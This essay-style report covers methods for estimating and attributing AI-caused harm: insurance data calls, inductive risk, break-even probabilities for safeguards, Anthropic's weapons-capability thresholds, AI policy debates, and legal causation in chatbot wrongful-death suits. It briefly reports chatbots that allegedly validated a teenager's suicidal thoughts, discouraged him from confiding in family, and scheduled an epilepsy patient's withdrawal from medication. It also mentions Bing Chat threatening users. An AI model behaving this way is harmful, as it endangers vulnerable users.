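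In an annual exercise known as a data call, the Treasury publishes a detailed description of an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate their total losses and how much of those losses they and the government would each have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the buildings affected, and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Modelled losses from one imaginary attack, on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion.

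Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for catastrophes involving AI. War games about AI already exist, but nobody regularly has actuaries estimate the resulting losses. Insurers have the staff and data for this, and they are used to making estimates with their own money at stake. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the scenarios themselves to be useful, since thinking through a disaster tends to suggest countermeasures even when the loss estimate is poor.

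An obvious objection is that insurers are backing away from AI. *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that an industry standards body has issued a template excluding damage caused by generative AI from many claims. It argues that buyers and sellers have too little evidence to know how to price cover for such damage. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more mixed market, in which some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them explicitly and others don't mention them. Carpenter and colleagues answer that terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and now has a thriving market. But a government guarantee backs that market, so it doesn't show that insurers could carry extreme AI risks alone.

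A data call would also supply only part of an estimate. It would show how much a disaster would cost, which corresponds to the damage factor in the ransomware model, but not how likely the disaster is or how much AI adds to that likelihood. It is therefore hard to accept Carpenter and colleagues' claim that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes, because insurers who cost a scenario the Treasury has chosen don't have to say whether they find it plausible.

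Carpenter and colleagues present the idea as an experiment and don't price any AI risk themselves. They accept that an AI disaster could be global or set off further disasters, unlike the fairly contained attacks in the data calls.

### What an estimate should include

People who defend such estimates want each one to include a range, the assumptions that matter most, the values given by experts who disagreed, and a date for revision. In the invented ransomware example, the estimate might be that AI would add 20 to 600 successful attacks in 2027, most likely about 110, assuming that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defences stay as they are. It would also include the forecast of 2,000 more attacks from one of the nine experts, the reasons for that forecast, and a commitment to revise the estimate by June 2027.

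The range matters because the most likely value alone can look much more certain than it is. A reader who sees only the figure of ten criminal groups could mistake it for a count, but the researchers also thought one or 40 was possible. How much to trust a range built on a long chain of guesses and whether to act on a very small probability are separate disputes.

Stating the assumptions lets other people change them. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access because people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI systems. If a new safeguard kept half of the attackers from getting that access, a reader could roughly halve the estimate of added attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest including such a factor as safeguards improve.

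Dissenting values are necessary because experts often don't signal that their estimates are unusual. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine experts did this, using a correlation that would equal 1 if the ranges widened exactly in step with the disagreement. The average was 0.38, and one expert's was only 0.08. A published average would hide strong disagreement from an expert who was just as sure as the rest.

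Estimates also go out of date. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to steal and encrypt files but now increasingly just steals them, so a model of its older attacks would need new stages. Murray and colleagues say their models will need constant updating but don't set a date for it. An annual data call would set a date every year.

Forecasters can also revise their estimates when they see new evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up to the epidemic study, forecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial of AI help and then saw the actual result. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had come closer than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but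 they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have followed the group. They also said in advance that they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak to double if a future trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful.

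## The case for letting the stakes set the standard

On the third view, how sure someone has to be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% a year doesn't expect one to happen, but her estimate may still be reason enough to pay for safeguards, because missing a real danger of that size would do far more harm than guarding against one that isn't there.

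### Rudner's belt buckles and Douglas's rats

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner points out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester should be very confident before accepting that a drug contains less than a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, since an error could kill people. She can rely on much weaker evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

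One reply is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, so she has made the same kind of decision. This doesn't quite seem to follow, because she could offer 5% as a rough estimate without treating it as settled.

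Heather Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists make many choices before they report anything, and that the people who use the results never see most of them. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven members of the 1990 panel, which met at the paper industry's request, couldn't agree and settled the matter by majority vote.

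A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will make dioxins look safer than they may be, and the public suffers if she is wrong. If she calls every borderline case a cancer, industry may pay for needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved this, because other liver damage revealed the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases were. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

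Douglas thinks values should help only to decide which error to risk when the evidence is unclear. They shouldn't decide what the slides show, and a pathologist who sees tumours because she wants to see them is doing bad science. Douglas later wrote, in a phrase quoted in *Inductive Risk*, that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

People who test AI systems make similar choices when they grade a chatbot's borderline answer to a laboratory question as useful or useless, and when they set the significance level of a trial. The strict level of 0.005 may suit a study of a writing aid, but a study of AI help with weapons may need a looser one so that it misses fewer real effects.

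### The break-even probability

The argument can yield a number. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would completely prevent a $10 billion loss.

| | The loss would happen without the safeguard | The loss would not happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys the safeguard | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer does not buy it | $10 billion | Nothing |

If *p* is the probability that the loss would happen without the safeguard, going without it has an expected cost of *p* × $10 billion. Buying the safeguard costs $10 million either way. The two costs are equal when *p* is $10 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.1%. In general, a safeguard that costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* is worth buying when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

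Few safeguards work perfectly. One that works half the time removes only half of the expected loss, so it is worth its cost only if *p* × ½ × $10 billion exceeds $10 million. This doubles the break-even probability to 0.2%. If the safeguard removes a share *e* of the risk, the break-even probability is *C*/(*eL*).

The required certainty rises as the stakes fall. If the same $10 million would prevent a loss of only $20 million, the developer should buy the safeguard only if the loss is more likely than not. Civil courts use this same standard, which is the special case of the rule where acting needlessly and failing to act are equally bad.

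A developer can often use the rule without a precise estimate. If she thinks *p* is between 0.5% and 5%, the whole range is above 0.1%, so more research wouldn't change her decision. If her range is 0.01% to 1%, which includes 0.1%, a trial might be worth paying for.

A safeguard's value depends on how much of the risk it would remove. In the epidemic forecasts, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by about 1.1 percentage points. Even if the epidemic cost only $10 billion, that cut would be worth $110 million a year.

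The rule also treats a loss a thousand times larger as exactly a thousand times worse. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would act at probabilities below *C*/*L*.

### Anthropic's decisions about Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a decision of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models above the threshold require stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic applied these protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not determined that Opus 4 was above the threshold, but the model did clearly better on the relevant tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the company could no longer rule out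 that it needed the protections.

The main protection is a set of classifiers, which are AI models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and has tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. The classifiers use extra computing power, which the company expected to be moderate, and sometimes block harmless questions. Vetted organisations can get exemptions.

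Anthropic reasons much as Rudner does, but gives no figures for *C*, *L* or *p*. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk, since a virus could spread far beyond its first victims. The company cites some evidence, including a trial in which people with Claude wrote better plans for acquiring a bioweapon than people with only the internet. But it acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large the risk is, and even about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

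Other developers reasoned similarly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy new ones. In the June 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk. It later judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either.

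### Too few experts and a lean towards "not crossed"

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, the model may have had too little computing power to show what it could do. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion about these weapons, although it had done so for some other risks.

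On the stakes view, the reviewers' complaint is serious even if Anthropic was right about the model. A claim that a model is safe also needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Three people's opinions might be enough in the belt buckle case, where less is at stake.

Another outside critic objects to the thresholds themselves. Anthropic would need evidence that a model can help someone through nearly the whole process of making a new weapon to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, and nobody can ethically run that test. But the company can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. The thresholds therefore favor a finding of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest. By Rudner's reasoning, they should favor "crossed", since wrongly concluding "not crossed" is the more serious mistake.

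The critic suggests adding warning levels below the main thresholds. Each would depend on something developers can measure, such as how much time novices save in a trial or how often a human has to correct the model. Developers would commit in advance to specific protections at each level.

Anthropic added protections without waiting for a crossed threshold, so the lean has so far affected its label for the model more than its safeguards. But that choice was voluntary, and a company's costs differ from society's. Suppose a company would bear only $100 million of a $10 billion loss and the public would bear the rest. A $10 million safeguard would break even for the company if the probability of the loss were 10%, compared with 0.1% for society as a whole. A company that follows the rule in its own interest will therefore buy too few safeguards, which is an argument for binding commitments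 or regulation.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments have to make similar decisions, usually with less information than the developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called their problem an "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence and AI capabilities improve suddenly, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

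The 2025 edition mentions two kinds of policy that might ease the dilemma. Some policies trigger specific protections when new evidence of a risk appears, so people can agree on the response before they agree on the risk. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the precaution.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence regulation needs. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

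Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence systematically underrepresents some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much harder to measure than others. A good safety record can also mislead people about rare disasters, as when warnings about the space shuttle Challenger went unheeded partly because its earlier launches had succeeded. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

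They also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do, for instance by banning a use of AI, while process regulation limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules, because these produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process regulation goals. Some people object that these would burden developers, but the largest developers have already publicly committed to the most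 demanding ones. Others worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

The break-even rule supports the distinction but also reveals a gap in the argument. Suppose the possible loss is $10 billion. Banning a product worth $1 billion would make sense only if the probability of the loss were above 10%. A registration scheme costing $100,000 would break even at 0.001% if it removed the whole risk, but registration alone doesn't remove any. If the information helped a regulator remove 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.1%. The scheme would still be far easier to justify than the ban, but its benefit depends on what the regulator does with the information, and Casper and colleagues say much less about that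 than about how cheap the rules would be.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, counts predictions, simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harm. The report points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, since physicists understand explosions far better than anyone understands how a new model will affect crime. The report also favours incident reporting, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are among the 15 goals. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much evidence should be necessary for expensive measures, such as blocking a release.

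### When a risk counts as ruled out

People often complain that "we cannot rule it out", as a reason for precautions, can never be refuted. No test can show that a risk is zero, so a safeguard justified this way could stay in place forever.

Anthropic's own record is a partial answer. It judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its threshold not to need the stricter protections. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on the tests, but the company judged that it still wasn't close to the threshold. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further evaluation showed the model didn't need them.

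The stakes view has a more general answer: a developer has to show only that the risk is below the break-even probability, not that it is zero. Evidence can in principle show this, although she may need a lot of it. If nobody succeeds in a trial with *n* participants, the result rules out a success rate above about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level. So it would take about 300 failures, with no successes, to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The probability of an attack depends on how many people try, as well as on their success rate.

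"Cannot rule out" is therefore a fair reason for a precaution only if the developer also states what would count as ruling the risk out. Anthropic's 2025 threshold doesn't quite do this, since it refers to models that "significantly assist" people without putting a number on the phrase.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, *C*/*L* is almost zero. A $10 million safeguard against a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10 million. Nobody can tell whether a new model's risk is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion, so anyone who imagines a big enough disaster could seem to justify almost any precaution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past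 data to calibrate the estimates.

As an extreme case, Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bomb, had wanted to be that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Few people would say they should have ignored the possibility because it was remote. But they could check it using physical theory, and nobody has a comparable theory for most AI disasters.

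Defenders of the rule can answer that a probability needs some support before it goes into the formula. Someone should be able to describe how the harm would happen and offer evidence about at least some of the steps. Anthropic, for example, relied on Opus 4's test results and on reports from outside testers that it behaved differently from any model they had seen.

They can also answer that passing the break-even test is not enough if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Removing a 1 in 10 million chance of a $100 trillion loss is worth $10 million, and removing a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss is worth $100 million. If each safeguard costs $10 million, both pass the test, but a developer who can afford only one should choose the second.

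These answers deal with the wildest claims. They help less when a danger has some evidence behind it but nobody can estimate its probability to within a factor of a hundred. The formula still gives an exact break-even figure, but people can't tell whether the probability is above or below it.

### The cost of caution

Precautions can do harm too. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, and a delayed release can delay a useful medicine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for dealing with severe risks from advanced AI, concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It works on some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the capabilities they depend on.

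Under the stakes view, all of these harms belong in *C*. If a $10 million safeguard also delays research worth $40 million, its total cost is $50 million, and the break-even probability against a $10 billion loss rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A developer who counts only her own spending will therefore adopt safeguards too readily, and she will adopt too few if she counts only her own share of the losses.

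Withholding a beneficial system is also a precaution, so the same rule applies to it. Suppose an AI diagnostic system would save 100 lives in its first year but might have a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people that year. If *p* is the probability of the flaw, withholding the system for the year means losing 100 lives to avoid 1,000 × *p* expected deaths, which is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. A regulator who thought the probability was 2% but withheld the system because she couldn't rule out a flaw would be giving up 100 lives to avoid 20 expected deaths. Supporters of driverless cars argue similarly when they blame road deaths on slow deployment.

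The benefit may be uncertain as well. If the diagnostic system has an even chance of saving nobody, withholding it would result in only 50 expected deaths, and the break-even probability falls to 5%. Claims that a system prevents harm therefore need scrutiny, as claims that it causes harm do, because an error in either can lead to deaths.

It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. A regulator who withholds the diagnostic system can approve it next year if a trial finds no flaw, although that won't help the patients who died in the meantime. A developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back if a trial later finds a danger. This is a reason to ask for more evidence before an irreversible release than before a reversible one, though the simple formula leaves it out.

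## The legal standard of more likely than not

A court usually has to decide what caused a harm after it has happened, when someone wants a company to pay for it. In a civil case, the person suing has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%.

To prove causation, a plaintiff normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for what the defendant did wrong. This "but for" test is close to the counterfactual account of harm, except that it compares what happened with a world without the fault. A family that sues over a missing safeguard has to show that the safeguard would have saved their son, not that he would have lived if chatbots didn't exist. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct usually fails that test too if the same harm would have happened without it,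 except where two causes were each enough on their own.

Studies describe groups, but a judge has to decide whether to award damages to one person. Lawyers therefore separate general causation (the product can cause this kind of injury) from specific causation (the product caused this person's injury).

### From a group's rate to one person's injury

Rates can be used to estimate the minimum probability of causation in a single case. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 users are injured with an AI system and 2 in 1,000 without it, and that who used the system was as good as random. Without the system, about 2 of the 1,000 users would have been injured instead of 3. At most two of the three injured users would have been injured anyway, so at least one was injured because of the system. If one of the three sues and the court knows nothing else about her, the probability that the system caused her injury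 is at least one third.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the rate with the system *r*₁ and the rate without it *r*₀. The share of users who would be harmed either way can't exceed *r*₀, so the share harmed only because of the system is at least *r*₁ − *r*₀. Dividing by *r*₁, the share actually harmed, gives

probability of causation ≥ (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the risk ratio. A ratio of 1.5 gives at least 33%, a ratio of 2 gives at least 50% and a ratio of 4 gives at least 75%. Any ratio above 2 therefore meets the civil standard, provided that the ratio itself is right.

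The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, that this lower limit is the best anyone can get from the two rates alone. They considered every population that could have produced the observed rates and looked for the lowest and highest probability of causation among them.

American courts were using a ratio of 2 well before that. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disease after swine flu vaccination, a federal court held that a ratio above 2 met the patient's burden of proof, according to *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law. The 1994 edition of federal judges' reference manual on scientific evidence called a ratio above 2 "the threshold", according to the same blog. Defence lawyers then argued that a claimant with a lower ratio must lose.

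### Why a ratio below 2 does not disprove causation

That argument is wrong because one third is only the minimum probability of causation in the example, not an estimate of it. The probability could be as high as 1, since the rates would be the same if the system had injured all three users and protected two others.

The probability equals one third only if the system never prevents the harm in anyone. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is a poor assumption for a chatbot, which might talk one user out of suicide and encourage another to attempt it.

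The epidemiologist Sander Greenland had been warning about this mistake for years. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), he complained that expert witnesses routinely presented 1 − 1/RR as the probability of causation without qualification, and that the error had entered precedents and legislation. He and James Robins had also pointed out that a count of extra cases misses harms that would have happened later anyway. Suppose a drug makes every patient with a fatal disease who takes it die a year earlier. If after ten years all the patients are dead, whether or not they took the drug, the risk ratio is 1 and there are no extra deaths to count.

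The philosopher Alex Broadbent reached a similar view in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*. He accepts that a ratio above 2 can prove causation when there is no other evidence, but denies that a ratio below 2 disproves it.

Chance error widens the range further. Even with 100,000 users in each group, the interval around the ratio runs from 1.25 to 1.8, so the lower limit on the probability of causation could be between 20% and 44%.

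Using a relative risk of 2 as the cut-off can also make companies pay too little or too much overall. Suppose a system never prevents harm, and 300 of its 100,000 users are injured when 200 would have been injured anyway. The system has caused 100 injuries, but each injured user can show only a one-third probability that it caused theirs, so all 300 lose unless they have other evidence. If only 100 would have been injured anyway, the probability is two thirds. All 300 then win, and the company pays for 100 injuries it didn't cause.

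### Adding a second source of data

More data can narrow the range, sometimes by a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug for his symptoms. In a randomised trial, 16 per 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.14, so the lower limit is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, the death rate was 2 per 1,000 among those who took the drug and 28 per 1,000 among those who avoided it.

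In a group of 2,000 patients outside the trial, half chose the drug. Based on the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths. Two patients who took the drug also died, so they must have died because of it, and the probability of causation is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures, and the result is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per 1,000, the expected number of deaths without the drug would have been 30. The two drug takers could have been among them, and the lower limit would drop from 100% to zero. A court would need very large and well-matched studies before it could rely on this method.

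Knowing more about the injured person can also narrow the limits. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) divides people into groups by known characteristics and calculates the limits for each group. Suppose the 3 harms per 1,000 were an average of 5 per 1,000 among teenagers and 1 per 1,000 among an equal number of adults, while the rate without the system was 2 per 1,000 for both. The lower limit would be 60% for an injured teenager, which is enough to win, and zero for an injured adult, compared with 33% for all users together.

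*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves the best possible limits on the probability of causation for outcomes with several levels, such as no injury, injury and death, and mentions legal attribution as one use. For chatbots, however, few of the rates needed in the formulas are available.

### The dispute over counterfactuals nobody can measure

Some statisticians distrust any count of people who would die with a treatment but live without it, because no test can identify those people.

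Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that good decisions need this idea anyway. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, dispute their main example, an imaginary treatment for a deadly disease. In a trial, the treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points, which looks excellent. When Mueller and Pearl add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they find that 21% of men would die with the treatment but survive without it. They conclude that ordinary analysis of the trial does not reveal this harm.

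Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the extra data. They use the same data to divide the men by whether they would have chosen the treatment. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 points among those who would have chosen it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. The figures imply that 30% of the men are in the second group, which gives the same 21% (70% of 30%). Doctors can find the harm and see who is at risk by asking patients what they would choose. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that the two approaches always agree on whether the data show any harm, as long as both use all the data and the two datasets can properly be combined.

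Their result seems decisive for choosing treatments, but it is less useful to a court. It concerns whether the data show that a treatment harms anyone in a group, while a judge has to decide whether the product harmed the particular person who is suing. The "but for" test requires the unobservable comparison that the sceptics would like to avoid. Their scepticism is still a good reason to distrust an expert who offers a precise probability for one death. Sarvet and Stensrud note that data determine the exact size of this kind of harm only in unusual cases, such as the example, where every man who would have refused the treatment would die if he received it.

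### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations.

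OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. It also argued that his misuse of the product was the cause, if anything could be called one, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. The first two points concern whether Raine would have died without the chatbot, while the misuse argument concerns who should bear the blame. OpenAI could be right about misuse even if Raine would have lived without the chatbot.

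No court had settled the question by late 2026. In February a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Swift reported from a July hearing that about two dozen suits had been filed, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

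In four of the first 12 suits, the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against encouraging or aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Proving a violation could help a family show that the company was negligent, but the family would still have to show that the negligence led to the death.

### How many deaths to expect among users

The number of suits is almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT causes suicides, because so many people use it. OpenAI put the number of users at about 700 million in September 2025. The World Health Organization counted roughly 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 700 million people would have about 63,000 suicides a year, or 1,200 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world population, so the true number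 could easily be half as large or somewhat larger.

Many of those who died would also have left disturbing conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations in a given week that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even with no effect from ChatGPT, there would be about 6,300 such records a year if just one in ten of the 63,000 had told it about their suicidal thoughts.

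The same arithmetic does not show that OpenAI's chatbot is harmless. If the chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it would add about 3,150 deaths a year, and nobody would notice them among the other 63,000. For any one family, the probability that the chatbot caused the death would have a lower limit of only about 5% (1 − 1/1.05).

People who confide in a chatbot may already be more distressed than others, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether the chatbot raised the risk of suicide. A randomised trial would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the ordinary suicide rate at the usual 0.05 significance level, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 5% rise would take about 70 million in each group. No ethics board would approve a trial designed to count suicides, so a family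 is unlikely ever to have a reliable risk ratio to show a court.

### What conversation records can add

Unlike most people harmed by a drug or a chemical, families have a dated record of what the chatbot wrote and how the user answered. This record can show whether a plan existed before the conversations began, whether the user acted on what the chatbot wrote or changed his mind after a reply, and whether he had other sources of help or information. OpenAI says that Raine told ChatGPT he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

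A court can in principle combine this evidence with a starting probability. Suppose the starting probability that the chatbot made the difference is one third, or odds of 1 to 2. If the record contains messages that are four times as likely in cases where the chatbot made the difference as in cases where it didn't, the odds become 4 to 2, or a probability of 67%. If the messages are instead half as likely in such cases, perhaps because the user had already made a firm plan, the odds become 1 to 4, or 20%. Nobody has measured how likely any kind of message is in either case, so jurors would have to judge this themselves.

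Earlier risk factors are central to OpenAI's defence, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem. A user with a history of suicidal thoughts has a higher risk of dying even without the chatbot, but the formula depends on the ratio of the risk with the chatbot to the risk without it. If a chatbot raised one person's risk from 1% to 3% and another's from 0.01% to 0.03%, the lower limit on the probability that it caused the death would be two thirds for both. A history of suicidal thoughts helps the company only if it means the chatbot made little difference to the existing risk.

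If his family's account is right, the death of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, in April 2026 has fewer rival explanations. They describe a healthy boy with no history of mental illness who had spent three months discussing philosophy with ChatGPT. They say that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that the police found no family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). So far, though, this is only the family's account, and parents and police can miss a teenager's distress.

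Records are most persuasive when physical evidence supports them. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after tapering off her seizure medication. Her parents' complaint says that ChatGPT wrote the day-by-day schedule and that her blood contained a fifth of the lowest effective level of the drug, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off it. The evidence therefore covers the advice, the missed doses and the low drug level, and suggests what her doctor would have done instead.

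Even here, the evidence of causation has gaps. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* reports that Wan feared the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews. She might therefore have stopped taking it without the chatbot. Some epilepsy patients also die suddenly while taking their medication. But the chats seem to offer evidence of her intentions too. According to Realtid, the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found at least 158 occasions on which she expressed worry. Someone who keeps asking whether a plan is safe might well have abandoned it if the answer had been no.

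One set of conversations can also raise more than one question of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a separate one over his mother's death. Without deciding either question, the judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his.

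### When European courts must presume causation

The European Union has made causation easier to prove for people injured by complex products. Its Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the link in two situations.

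- She has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- She faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. She must then show that the link is likely.

The directive's preamble gives an example of such difficulty, in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The refusal alone is not enough for the court to presume that the defect caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

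The second rule's usefulness depends on the meaning of "likely", which the directive does not define. If it means a probability above 50%, the rule barely helps someone who only has to meet that standard anyway. It presumably means something less, at least in countries whose courts normally require a probability well above 50%, since the directive leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law.

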